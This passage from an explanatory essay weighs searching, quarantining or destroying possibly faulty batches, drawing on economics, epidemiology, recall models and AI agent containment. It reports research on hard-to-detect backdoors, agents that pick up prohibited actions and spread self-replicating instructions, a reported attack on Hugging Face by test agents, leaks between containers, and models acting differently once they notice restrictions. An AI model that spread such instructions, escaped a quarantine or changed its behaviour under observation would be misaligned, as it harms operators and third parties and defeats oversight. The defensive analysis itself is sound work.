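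Backdoors are harder to find in larger models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a research programme on backdoors that a US intelligence agency began in 2019. They found that analysing weights works best on small models when there are sound ones to compare them with, and works much less well on larger models. Working backwards to find the input that triggers a backdoor was arguably more successful, but needs far more computing. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs.

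Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient method can detect from the weights. The proofs apply when the investigator has only the suspect file. An investigator who also has the original can see that the two files differ, even without knowing what the change does. But if the attacker altered the master file before the operator copied it, the hashes of all sixty-three copies match, and the operator has no sound copy for comparison.

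## Holding copies in quarantine during the search

A search can take minutes, as in ByteDance's training jobs, or weeks, as with Anthropic's bugs, and the operator has to decide what to do with the suspect units in the meantime. Quarantine stops them from doing more harm, preserves them as evidence and leaves the operator free to destroy them later. However, the operator loses the use of every sound unit in the batch until the hold ends.

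### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry set out the economic case for waiting before permanently altering a natural area whose future value is unknown. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but building is irreversible. Destroying a suspect batch is also irreversible, and holding it in quarantine keeps that choice open.

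Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The operator makes a first decision, learns the truth, and then decides again if the batch still exists. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the operator doesn't yet know, and let the batch be worth $B_k(\theta)$ if the operator keeps it in the second period and $B_d(\theta)$ if not. The *option value* of waiting is

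$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_k(\theta),B_d(\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_k(\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B_d(\theta)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the average result if the operator learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result if the operator chooses now based on averages. The difference is never negative, because an operator who learns the truth can still make the same choice they would have made without it.

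Suppose a batch has a 30% chance of a shared fault. In service, it is worth 100 if sound but would cause a loss of 300 if faulty. Returning it to service now is worth $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$ on average, and destroying it is worth nothing, so an operator who had to choose today would destroy it. If an investigation will reveal whether the batch is faulty, the operator can hold it, then return it if it is sound and destroy it otherwise. This is worth $0.7 \times 100 = 70$ on average, so the option value is 70. If the hold costs 15 in storage and lost service, quarantine is still worth 55 more than destruction.

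The 70 is the value of learning, and the 55 is the net value of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that option value in environmental economics measures the first and option value in investment theory measures the second. Fisher had treated them as equivalent. An operator needs the net value. If the hold costs 10 a week, waiting stops being worthwhile after seven weeks, when the total cost reaches 70.

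Real investigations are less reliable, and the option value falls quickly as reliability drops. Suppose an investigation wrongly condemns a sound batch 10% of the time. If it always detects a shared fault, holding the batch until it finishes is worth 63 before costs. If it detects a shared fault 80% of the time, the value falls to 45. At 50% it is 18, which barely covers a hold costing 15. At 30% it is zero, because a clean result would no longer justify returning the batch to service.

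The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Operators can easily neglect the third, but a batch that sits in a warehouse while nobody tests it costs money every week and has no option value.

The example also assumes that the hold is secure, which it wasn't on Asimov's ship. If a faulty batch has a 10% chance each week of escaping and causing the loss of 300, the expected damage adds about 9 to the weekly cost of 10. The longest worthwhile hold then falls from seven weeks to less than four.

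### Faults that spread

Some faults pass from one unit to another, so an operator who waits may have more faulty units at the end than at the start. Epidemiologists have a simple way to tell whether isolating the obviously faulty ones will be enough. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, start from $R_0$, the number of people that one infected person goes on to infect when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. An outbreak grows if this number is above one. Let $e$ be the effectiveness of isolation once symptoms appear, and $t$ the share of spread that happens before symptoms or without them. Isolation prevents a fraction $e$ of the later spread, which is $1-t$ of the total, so it controls the outbreak if

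$$R_0\,[1-e(1-t)] < 1.$$

With $R_0 = 3$, $e = 0.9$ and $t = 0.2$, each case leads to 0.84 new ones and the outbreak dies out. With $t = 0.4$, each case leads to 1.38 and the outbreak grows. Even perfect isolation works only if $t$ is below $1/R_0$, here a third, so at $t = 0.4$ the operator also has to hold the contacts of each case before they show symptoms.

A slow response has the same effect as a disease that spreads before symptoms appear. Suppose a faulty unit spreads its fault at a steady rate for ten hours and shows symptoms after two, so $t = 0.2$. If staff take another two hours to isolate it, 40% of the spread has happened by then, and an outbreak that immediate isolation would have controlled grows instead.

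Fraser and colleagues estimated $R_0$ and $t$ for four viruses. The last column applies their formula with 90% effective isolation:

| Virus | New cases per case | Share of spread before symptoms | New cases per case with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS in Hong Kong | 2–4 | Under 11% | 0.8 at most |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Up to 20% | 0.4–2.8 |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | Up to 11.6 |
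| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Up to 5 |

"Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable" concluded that isolation alone could control SARS, and that smallpox also required tracing and quarantining contacts. Influenza would probably be very difficult to control even with both measures. HIV spreads no faster than smallpox, but so much of its spread comes before symptoms that neither measure would have done much in the early years.

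An operator who estimates $t$ during an outbreak can badly overestimate it, because isolation reduces spread after symptoms but not before. In the first example above, isolation leaves 0.6 new cases from spread before symptoms and 0.24 from spread afterwards, so 71% of the remaining spread comes before symptoms. Someone who put 71% into the formula with $R_0 = 3$ would wrongly conclude that isolation was failing. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that this share rises as isolation improves, so it cannot be used alone to judge whether an outbreak is controllable.

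Holding contacts is a compromise between acting only on observed cases and acting on the whole population. According to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, the first uses resources efficiently but often fails, while the second usually works but requires a great deal of resources. Contact tracing focuses on the individuals most likely to have caught the disease unnoticed. It worked against smallpox and SARS but not in Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic. Animal health authorities sometimes slaughter exposed herds instead of holding them.

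### How fast a quarantine has to be

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread much faster than viruses in people. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Most owners took sixteen days to fix the weakness it exploited, so only some kind of quarantine could have stopped it in time. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a similar worm in *Internet Quarantine* to find out how fast the quarantine would have to be.

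One simulation of an internet worm had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. The simulation compared *blacklisting*, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with *content filtering*, which blocks any message that contains the worm, whoever sends it. The worm counted as contained if it reached no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours in 95% of the runs. Even with every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting had to start within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began.

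The 20-minute figure comes from the same threshold as in disease control. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second took about 20 minutes to find its next victim. If the system blocks each machine sooner than that, each infection leads to fewer than one new infection on average. Blacklisting also needs a new entry for every infected machine, whereas a content filter needs only one description of the worm to stop all later infections.

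Faster worms leave less time to respond. For a worm trying 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% required a reaction within three minutes with blacklisting, or within 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering required a reaction within about two minutes, which is too little time for a person to investigate and approve the response.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. Filters at the 100 largest internet networks would cover 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm trying 100 addresses a second would still reach at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly the filters started. The location of the filters mattered more than their number. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the 40 largest networks kept the original worm below 5% of vulnerable machines, while filters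 protecting the customers of three-quarters of all networks let it reach over 25%.

Content filtering relies on the worm looking the same each time, so a worm that rewrites its own code can evade it. Harmful instructions that spread between AI agents can evade it without being designed to, because an agent can pass on the same instruction in different words.

### Spread between AI agents

Agents can influence each other even if nobody meant to connect them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

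It isn't clear how the agents came to use the same board. One may have told others through an unnoticed channel, but Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may also have found it independently or had a common input. If the idea spread from agent to agent, quarantining the first few early enough could have stopped it. If each agent came up with it because they all had the same weights and similar tasks, quarantining the first few would not have stopped new agents from finding the board.

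Wu and colleagues built twenty test scenarios to measure how readily agents adopt bad behaviour from others. They gave agents either a normal task or a record of unfinished work in which an earlier agent had begun something prohibited. Across four model set-ups, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with the bad record. The bad record also led to harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often than directly asking the agent to do the same thing.

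Twenty scenarios are too few to measure a rare fault. By the rule of three, even zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%. The researchers also wrote the bad records with a modified model and inserted them directly, so they didn't observe a fault spreading by itself. But the results suggest that an agent's good performance on its own tasks is weak evidence that it can safely stay in contact with a faulty one.

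Wu and colleagues also checked whether agents running in separate containers, which are closed-off software environments on the same computer, were isolated from each other. With the default settings of one popular testing tool, a program in one container could read a file served from another. Turning off the receiving container's network access prevented this, and the program could still work locally. The same kind of attempt failed with another tool, which gave each project its own network. An operator should therefore test a quarantine by trying to send something out of it.

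The spread of a harmful message depends as much on how many agents can read it as on how persuasive it is. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models a message that reaches $k$ agents, each of which adopts it with probability $p$, so it can keep spreading only if $kp$ is above one. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model tested passes this threshold once there are more than ten agents, which implies that $p$ is about 0.1. With fifty agents, each case would then produce 4.9 others. If a fifth of that spread happened before anybody noticed, and isolation then prevented 90% of the rest, each case would still produce 1.4 new ones. Letting each post reach only twenty agents would reduce this to about 0.6.

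Agents differ widely from the average in how much they spread a fault. In long simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 43% of infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. SARS had a similar pattern, and Fraser and colleagues thought that isolating its few biggest spreaders early would have had a dramatic effect. The operator can't know in advance which agents will spread a fault most, but can count how many others read each agent's output and quarantine those with the most readers first.

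### Repairing the agents

Removing the original faulty agent may come too late if it has already misled others. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that dealt only with the attacking agents to defences that also dealt with the agents they had misled. After three rounds of conversation, leaving the misled agents alone raised the success rate by 11% for attacks through memory and 30% for attacks through tools.

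Their method replaces the attackers with copies of a sound agent and edits harmful content out of the misled agents' replies. These are the success rates after three rounds with GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | No defence | With INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Through tools | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Through memory | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Misleading instructions on common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the last group of attacks still worked. The method also uses the pattern of contacts to correct its mistakes. An agent can only have been misled by an agent it talks to, so if the detector flags an agent whose neighbours all look sound, either the flag is a false positive or the detector has missed a faulty neighbour. The system distinguishes the two cases by checking whether the flagged agent's suspicion score is rising.

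Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, tested repair in a larger group of 128 agents, all running the same small model. In each round the agents talked in pairs and shared images from memory. Four agents started with an image that caused harmful behaviour and tended to be chosen repeatedly. Over 95% of the agents became infected at some point in 64 rounds without a defence, compared with at most 5.47%, or seven agents, with the new repair method.

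Each agent in this system regularly simulates conversations in which it plays several different characters. A sound agent picks varied images for them, but an infected one keeps picking the same image. If the infection is recent, the system deletes the latest item from the agent's memory. If it is older, the system repeatedly halves the memory and tests each half, as an operator would halve a batch, until only a few suspect items remain, then deletes them. In the two settings that Ma, Yang and Zhang report first, the test flagged 92–96% of infected agents and 6.67% of sound ones. A sound agent flagged by mistake loses a few images, which does less harm than scrapping the agent would.

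In their mathematical model, only half the agents are on the receiving end of a conversation in each round. An infection therefore grows from a low level if the chance of catching it from an infected partner in a conversation is more than twice the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. If the chance of catching it is 40%, the system must repair more than 20% of the infected agents each round to keep the infection from growing.

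An earlier defence, *Cowpox* (2025), gives some agents a harmless "cure" that spreads through the group like the infection. Ma, Yang and Zhang, who were promoting a rival method, found in their tests that the infection often reached nearly all agents before the cure did. Cured agents also tended to retrieve the same item every time instead of doing their normal work.

Restarting an agent may not repair it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of a self-spreading instruction in OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, on an isolated network. Once the instruction was in an agent's startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Running agents in disposable environments that couldn't change the startup file reduced complete chains of infection to zero. Written warnings to the agents were much less effective, and the best one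 cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

### Steps between full service and shutdown

An operator can restrict an AI instance in stages, which is difficult with a robot or a cow. Each stage removes some ability to do harm and has its own cost:

| Measure | What it stops | What it preserves | What it loses or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict tools | Actions through those tools | The conversation and much ordinary work | Harmful text and messages can still get out |
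| Revoke credentials | Access to other systems | The instance and its context | Tasks fail halfway, and sound instances with the same credentials lose access too |
| Cut communication | Spread to other agents | Work that needs no outside contact | Joint tasks stop, and harmful text stays in shared memory |
| Pause and save state | Everything the instance itself does | Context, memory and files for later replay | Deadlines pass, and programs it started elsewhere keep running |
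| Stop | Everything the instance itself does | Only what staff have saved | Unsaved context is gone, and programs elsewhere keep running |

The first step depends on the danger. If the fault may be spreading, the operator should urgently cut communication for every instance that has read the suspect's messages or shared its memory. Logs can identify these instances much more completely than a patient can recall recent contacts. If the danger is that an instance will move money or delete files, revoking its credentials matters more. If each instance has its own credentials, the operator can lock out one without affecting the others.

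The operator should save the instance's state before imposing any restriction it could notice, as long as the delay is safe. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise that it has suddenly lost its tools, and behave differently from then on. Investigators can use the saved copy to replay the failure under the original conditions. None of these measures prevents someone from starting new instances with the same fault, so if the fault may be in the weights, the operator also has to consider locking them.

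Pausing is the most secure way to hold any kind of unit, because a paused instance doesn't compute anything and so can't try to escape. But it also can't show a fault. People in quarantine develop symptoms if they are ill, so time alone helps to clear them, whereas a paused AI instance is in the same condition after a month as on the first day. To learn anything, investigators have to run it, or a copy of its saved state, somewhere without outside connections.

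### When to let them out

Authorities must quarantine people exposed to a disease for well beyond the average time to symptoms. SARS patients took 4.25 days on average to develop symptoms, with a standard deviation of nearly four days, so a 4.25-day quarantine would have released many people who were about to fall ill. For an AI instance, the equivalent of days in quarantine is the number of tasks completed. If the fault appeared in about 2% of the failed instance's tasks, an exposed instance should complete about 150 similar tasks without a failure before release.

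Clean trials are better evidence when investigators also know the cause. If they have traced the failure to a planted note in memory, they can delete the note, replay the saved context and check that the failure is gone. They should also check everywhere the note could return from, including startup files, shared memory and other agents that may have copied it. If an instance's context has little value, the operator can skip all of this, save the evidence, discard the instance and start a new one from clean files.

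The operator can restore released instances' abilities from least to most risky, starting with tools that only read data and ending with messages to other agents and credentials for systems where mistakes are permanent. The operator should keep monitoring the instances at each stage, because a fault that needs a particular tool can't appear until the instance has that tool again.

A hold also needs a deadline, and the operator should decide at the start what to do if there is no answer by then. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of a shared fault, an investigation with 50% sensitivity was worth 18. The hold cost 10 a week, so it was worth waiting less than two weeks. The operator should continue the hold if the answer is a week away, but destroy the batch now if it is two weeks away or more.

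## When destroying the batch is better than searching it

Calvin and Bogert never estimate how much harm Nestor 10 could do, so their argument about destroying the robots is hard to settle. If all the costs are expressed in dollars, an operator can calculate how large that harm would have to be to justify destroying the robots, as Calvin proposes.

### What each option costs

Suppose an operator has 63 units worth $100,000 each and knows that exactly one is faulty. Testing a unit costs $8,000. The test misses the faulty unit 10% of the time, and we assume for now that it never flags a sound one. Let $H$ be the harm, in dollars, that the faulty unit will do if it stays in service.

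| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all the units in service | $H$ | Below about $0.67 million |
| Test each unit once and release all that pass | $604,000 + 0.1$H$ | Between about $0.67 million and $57 million |
| Destroy all the units | $6.3 million | Above about $57 million |

The $604,000 consists of $504,000 for the tests and $100,000 for the faulty unit, which counts as a loss even if the test misses it. For $N$ units worth $v$ each, with a test that costs $c$ and misses the fault with probability $m$, destruction becomes cheaper than this search when the harm exceeds

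$$\frac{N(v-c)-v}{m}.$$

The miss rate matters much more than the price of the test. Halving the price raises the threshold only from $57 million to about $59 million, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it to about $570 million. If a unit is worth less than about $8,130, destroying the batch is cheaper than searching it, however small the harm. The same is true of many AI instances, because restarting one with a short conversation costs almost nothing, while a person may need an hour to read its logs.

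Under the second option in the table, the operator releases the batch after 63 clean results. But an operator who knows that one unit is faulty also knows that the test has missed it, and has no good reason to release the batch. Destroying the batch only in that case costs $1.22 million on average: $504,000 for the tests, plus a 90% chance of losing one unit and a 10% chance of losing all of them. This is less than a fifth of the cost of destroying everything immediately, and it doesn't depend on $H$. If misses are independent, repeating the search until the faulty unit turns up costs even less, about $660,000 on average.

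So under these assumptions, immediate destruction is never the cheapest choice, even if an escape would be catastrophic. Any case for it must rest on something the assumptions leave out.

### What favours destruction

The test can also produce false positives. If it flags 1% of sound units, the operator loses only $62,000 in sound units on average. The greater danger is that the test misses the faulty unit and flags at least one sound one, so the operator scraps the wrong unit and releases the faulty one. This happens in about 4.6% of searches. If the operator still destroys the batch when the test flags nothing, the search now costs about $0.99 million plus 0.046$H$, and immediate destruction is cheaper if the harm $H$ exceeds about $114 million. Retesting each flagged unit, for $8,000, would catch most of these mistakes.

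An unknown number of faulty units causes a similar problem, because the operator can't tell when the search is complete. Suppose there are three, and each one that escapes does harm $H$. A single round of tests misses an average of 0.3 faulty units, and the threshold for destruction drops from $57 million to about $18 million. With ten faulty units, the threshold is about $4.8 million.

The faulty unit may also do its damage before the search ends. If there is a 5% chance of this, and immediate destruction would prevent it, then searching first and destroying the batch only if the search fails costs $1.22 million plus 0.05$H$. Immediate destruction is cheaper when $H$ is above about $102 million. At a 20% chance, this threshold falls to about $25 million.

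The threshold is lowest when the faulty unit can pass every test. A search then adds cost without reducing the risk, so the operator should destroy the batch if the expected harm exceeds its value of $6.3 million. Calvin was in this position after her first tests failed. Her batch was worth about $1.9 million, so destroying it was cheaper if she expected an escape to do more harm than that.

If all the copies share the fault, the operator has no sound units to save. The $6.3 million is already lost unless somebody can repair the units. The search can stop early because nearly all of the first few tests will find the fault.

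### Deming's all-or-none rule

The options above test either every unit or none. W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that a factory should likewise test all of its incoming parts or none of them, because testing only some is never the cheapest plan. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists his assumptions: the factory is considering only one kind of part, it tests the finished product before passing it on, the product fails if and only if the part is defective, and the factory has spares to replace defective parts.

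Let $p$ be the fraction of parts that are defective, $k_1$ the cost of testing a part, $k_2$ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one, and $k$ the cost of a replacement part. Testing a part costs $k_1 + pk$ on average, and using it untested costs $p(k_2+k)$. The replacement cost cancels out, so testing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{k_1}{k_2}.$$

This comparison is the same for every part, so if testing one of them is worthwhile, testing them all is. A factory that tests a fraction $f$ of its parts pays $fk_1 + (1-f)pk_2 + pk$ per part. This cost is linear in $f$, so it is lowest when the factory tests either nothing or everything. The rule still holds when tests give wrong results, as long as the errors are independent.

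In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit for 30 cents, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective, but just 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting almost $18 on each television. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

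Deming's rule relies on a steady defect rate. In *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985), Papadakis points out that a factory must monitor the process continuously with control charts and keep any batch made while the process was out of control from reaching the inspection point. A factory that stops testing therefore still needs occasional checks to confirm that the rate hasn't changed. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make full inspection unnecessary, but in several of Papadakis's industrial cases it remained necessary indefinitely.

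The rule also assumes that testing one unit gives no information about the others, which isn't true for the batch of sixty-three. There the operator can stop testing once the faulty unit is found, which takes about 35 tests on average. An operator who doesn't need all the results at once can therefore save nearly half the cost of testing.

A unit's condition can also be evidence about its neighbours. *Economic optimization of off-line inspection in a process subject to failure* (Finkelshtein, Herer and colleagues, 2005) covers machines that go wrong for a while and then recover. In its example, a machine prints fast-food wrappers, and the paper slips out of line about once in 10,000 sheets and stays that way for about 100. One bad wrapper makes those next to it suspect, and two good ones a short distance apart make it likely that those between them are good. The cheapest plan will usually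 test some units and judge the rest by their neighbours. But inspecting a wrapper costs 80 cents and scrapping a good one costs 4 cents, so a test is worth doing only if it saves more than twenty good wrappers.

### When to recall units already sold

Once copies have reached customers, the operator often can't test them and has to learn from how they perform in use. *Optimal Decision Rules for Product Recalls* (Sezer and Haksöz, 2012) models a company that has sold a number of copies of a product at the same time. There is a small probability of a manufacturing fault that would make copies wear out sooner on average and require a recall of every copy. When a copy wears out, its owner inspects it and may discover the fault, but the inspection never finds a fault that isn't there.

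The company can recall the product at any time by refunding the price $P$ of every copy. If an owner discovers the fault first, the company pays a much larger penalty $K$ for every copy. In deciding how long to wait, the company must weigh the risk of this penalty against the chance of refunding sound products unnecessarily.

At any moment, the company needs to know two things: how many copies still work, and the odds that the fault exists. While nothing wears out, the odds fall, because faulty copies would be wearing out faster. Each time a copy wears out and passes inspection, the odds are multiplied by

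$$m\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$ are the rates at which faulty and sound copies wear out, and $m$ is the chance that an inspection misses the fault. The ratio of the rates raises the odds, and the clean inspection lowers them slightly.

Sezer and Haksöz find the best rule by working backwards from the case of one remaining copy. They compare the cost of recalling now with the expected cost of waiting for the next copy to wear out and then choosing again. The company should recall as soon as the odds exceed a threshold, which depends on how many copies still work. The odds rise only when a copy wears out, so the company needs to reconsider only then.

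In their numerical example, the company has sold 15 copies at a price of 4, the penalty is 100, and the initial probability of a fault is 1%. Faulty copies last half as long as sound ones and inspections miss the fault 90% of the time, so each clean inspection multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.8. In a simulation where the fault was present, the rule triggered a recall when the eleventh copy wore out. With the simulated times, the formula gives a 16% probability of a fault after ten copies and 25% after eleven, so the company should recall while it still believes the product is probably sound.

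Even so, the recall would often come too late, because the eleven inspections would expose the fault 69% of the time and the company would already have paid the penalty. The threshold also rises as copies wear out, because fewer inspections remain to expose the fault. When one copy is left, a recall is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 48%.

In another version, the company makes its own private inspection after each public one. If the company finds the fault, it should recall immediately. In the simulation of this version, the company again recalled after eleven copies, although its private inspections had found nothing. How quickly copies wore out was better evidence than the inspections.

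The model minimises the company's costs, so harm to customers counts only if it affects the penalty. If the company in the example had sold a single copy and the penalty were below 48, recalling that copy would never be worthwhile, even if the company were certain it was faulty. Sezer and Haksöz suggest that regulators could use models like theirs to set the fines.

*Three Essays on Product Recall Decision Optimization* (Yao, 2017) uses customer returns as the evidence instead. Yao and Mahmut Parlar published a version of this work in 2019 as *Product recall timing optimization using dynamic programming*. In the model, a company has sold $M$ units with a warranty that lasts several periods. At the start of each period, it can recall the units still with customers or continue. A recall has a fixed cost plus a cost for each of those units. If the company continues, it pays for each return when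 it arrives and, at the end of the warranty, for the goodwill lost on all the returned units.

Suppose a company has four units in use, each with a 25% expected chance of being returned in a period. A recall costs 5 plus 2 for each remaining unit. Without a recall, each new return costs 1, and lost goodwill costs 3 per returned unit, including earlier returns. If two units have been returned by the start of the last period, a recall costs 9 and continuing costs 8 on average, so the company continues. If three have been returned, a recall costs 7 and continuing costs 10 on average, so it recalls the last unit.

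In the fuller version, the company also learns the defect rate from the returns. It starts with an estimate equivalent to having seen, say, one return in ten trials. After each period, it adds the new returns to the return count and the units customers had during that period to the trial count. The timing of returns can then matter as well as their number. In an example with ten units and four periods, nine units have come back after two periods. The company should recall the last unit if at least four of them came back in the first period, and otherwise continue. Early returns imply a higher defect rate because they leave fewer units with customers in the second period. The difference in cost is tiny, though. With three returns in the first period, continuing costs 29.98 on average and a recall costs 30.

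A higher fixed cost makes the company wait for more returns, and a higher goodwill cost makes it recall sooner. When the recall cost grew over time in Yao's example, the company acted much as before in the early periods and waited for many more returns in the later ones, so the rising cost didn't encourage early recalls.

Yao's model makes recalls look better than they should because it assumes that a recall removes the goodwill cost of units customers have returned, even though those customers have already had a bad product. This is partly why the company in the small example recalls when only one unit is left. The fixed cost of the recall could include this lost goodwill, but it would then have to rise with each return.

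### How managers decide

Few managers calculate thresholds like these. The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't specify how a medical device manufacturer should weigh the reasons for and against a recall, so managers often rely on their own judgement. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) tested what influences that judgement in an experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device company, and repeated it with 614 people recruited online.

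Participants were less likely to recall a device if a physician could detect the defect before using it. This agrees with the expected-cost calculation, since a defect noticed in time does less harm. In a further study with 372 online participants, detectability influenced the decision through both the harm they expected to patients and the expected cost of the recall, but more strongly through harm.

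Participants were also more likely to recall the product if they understood the cause of the defect. This is reasonable if knowing the cause makes a recall cheaper, and Ball and colleagues found that perceived cost explained part of the effect. But it also means managers hesitate most when they can't explain a fault, which is when they can't rule out that every unit has it. If developers can't explain an AI model's failure, the same hesitation could lead them to keep running copies that all share the fault. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, and managers may behave differently when their careers are at stake.

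Research on American toy companies gives some support to this concern. Hora and colleagues, cited by Yao, found that recalls for design flaws came longer after the first sale than recalls for manufacturing defects. Every copy shares a design flaw, so each month of delay exposes more customers. The researchers measured the delay from the first sale, not the first complaint, so it may be due to late discovery as much as to reluctance.

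Investors may also influence the decision. Yao cites a study by Davidson and Worrell in which share prices fell further when companies replaced a product than when they checked and repaired it, so a manager who wants to protect the share price has a reason to avoid the most thorough remedy. However, a later study of medical devices found no significant stock market penalty.

### When nobody knows how bad it could be

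All these calculations need an estimate of the harm, and sometimes nobody has a good one. Suppose an escape would probably cost $1 million but has a one in 1,000 chance of costing $100 billion. The expected harm is about $101 million, and an operator choosing between the three options in the first table should destroy the batch. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected harm is about $11 million and the operator should search. No experiment on 63 units could distinguish these two probabilities.

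The *precautionary principle* is a response to this kind of ignorance. In the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly modest, since the measures must still be cost-effective. Under a stronger version, the operator ignores the probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule decision theorists call *maximin*.

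Maximin rules out leaving the batch in service, but it can also rule out a sensible search. In the original example, with a secure hold and no false positives, the worst result of searching first is paying $504,000 for tests and then destroying the batch anyway. Destroying it immediately avoids that expense, so maximin leads to that choice, even though searching first saves about $5 million on average.

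A more general objection is that strong precaution can justify destroying anything, because someone can imagine a hidden catastrophic fault in any batch, including its replacement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option has risks and the principle therefore forbids them all. For example, if the 63 units are a region's ventilators, destroying them could kill patients.

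The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, which uses maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and face a bad outcome that is both unacceptable and realistic. Calvin's case nearly meets these conditions. She could describe exactly how a robot with the weakened law might kill somebody, she had no reliable estimate of the chance, and the batch was worth under $2 million. The ventilator case doesn't meet the second condition, because patients need the ventilators.

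These conditions leave room for judgement, since people disagree about what is realistic, but they require anyone who wants to destroy a batch to explain how the harm would happen. The operator doesn't need an exact figure for the harm if every reasonable estimate is on the same side of the $57 million threshold. If the estimates fall on both sides, the operator can quarantine the batch while improving the test, which prevents most of the harm as long as the hold is secure.

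### What the sound units are worth

The calculation values a sound unit at $100,000, but the market price may leave out much of the unit's value. If a manufacturer destroys its stock of a device, a patient who needs that device may have no substitute, and would bear much of the loss from the manufacturer's decision.

Destruction can also waste things that are still useful. After the Canadian meat company XL Foods recalled beef in 2012, six hundred tons of it went to landfill in intact packaging. Yao objects that the beef could have been used in other ways, such as being rendered into fat and meal. An operator who can't trust a unit in its original job should therefore check whether it would be safe in a less demanding one before destroying it.

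If the units are living things, destroying a sound one may wrong it as well as its owner. People disagree about whether this could ever apply to AI systems. Some philosophers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, argue that a realistic chance that an AI system has interests is reason enough to give it some moral weight. Sceptics reply that a language model may talk about its feelings only because it learned from human writing, and that concern for it could leave people and animals worse off.

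Anyone who accepts that an AI system might have interests still needs to decide whether the model or each conversation has them. If the model does, deleting sixty-three instances leaves it intact as long as the weights still exist. If each conversation is a separate subject, as Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instances might be, the same deletion could end sixty-three subjects. An operator who is unsure can stop the instances and keep their saved contexts with the weights, which usually costs very little. Unlike a scrapped robot, a saved instance can resume if the operator later finds that it was sound.

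## Test or cull: how animal disease authorities decide

Veterinary authorities can't undo a cull if the animals turn out to have been healthy. Since cattle plague swept Europe in the early eighteenth century, they have had to choose between removing only the sick animals and killing every animal that might have caught the disease, a policy called *stamping out*. No other field has as long a record of choosing between searching a batch and destroying it. Officials have often killed animals that looked healthy or would have tested negative.

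### Why a negative test may not save an animal

A test done too early can miss an infection. Lumpy skin disease, a viral disease of cattle, can take four weeks to appear. According to Public Sénat's *Mortalité, contamination, abattage… L'épidémie de dermatose nodulaire en six questions* (2026), only 40% of infected cattle show symptoms, and blood tests on the others are inconclusive. Suppose a herd has five infected animals that look healthy, and a test detects each of them 60% of the time. The test will detect all five only 8% of the time, so officials who kill only the animals that test positive will usually leave at least one infected animal in the herd.

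Infection can also spread through the herd while officials wait for laboratory results, whereas a crack in one pump doesn't spread to the next. An infected cow can infect her neighbour an hour after a vet has taken the neighbour's blood, so the test would miss the new infection. Isolating only the visibly sick animals fails if much of the spread happens before symptoms appear, as with influenza in people.

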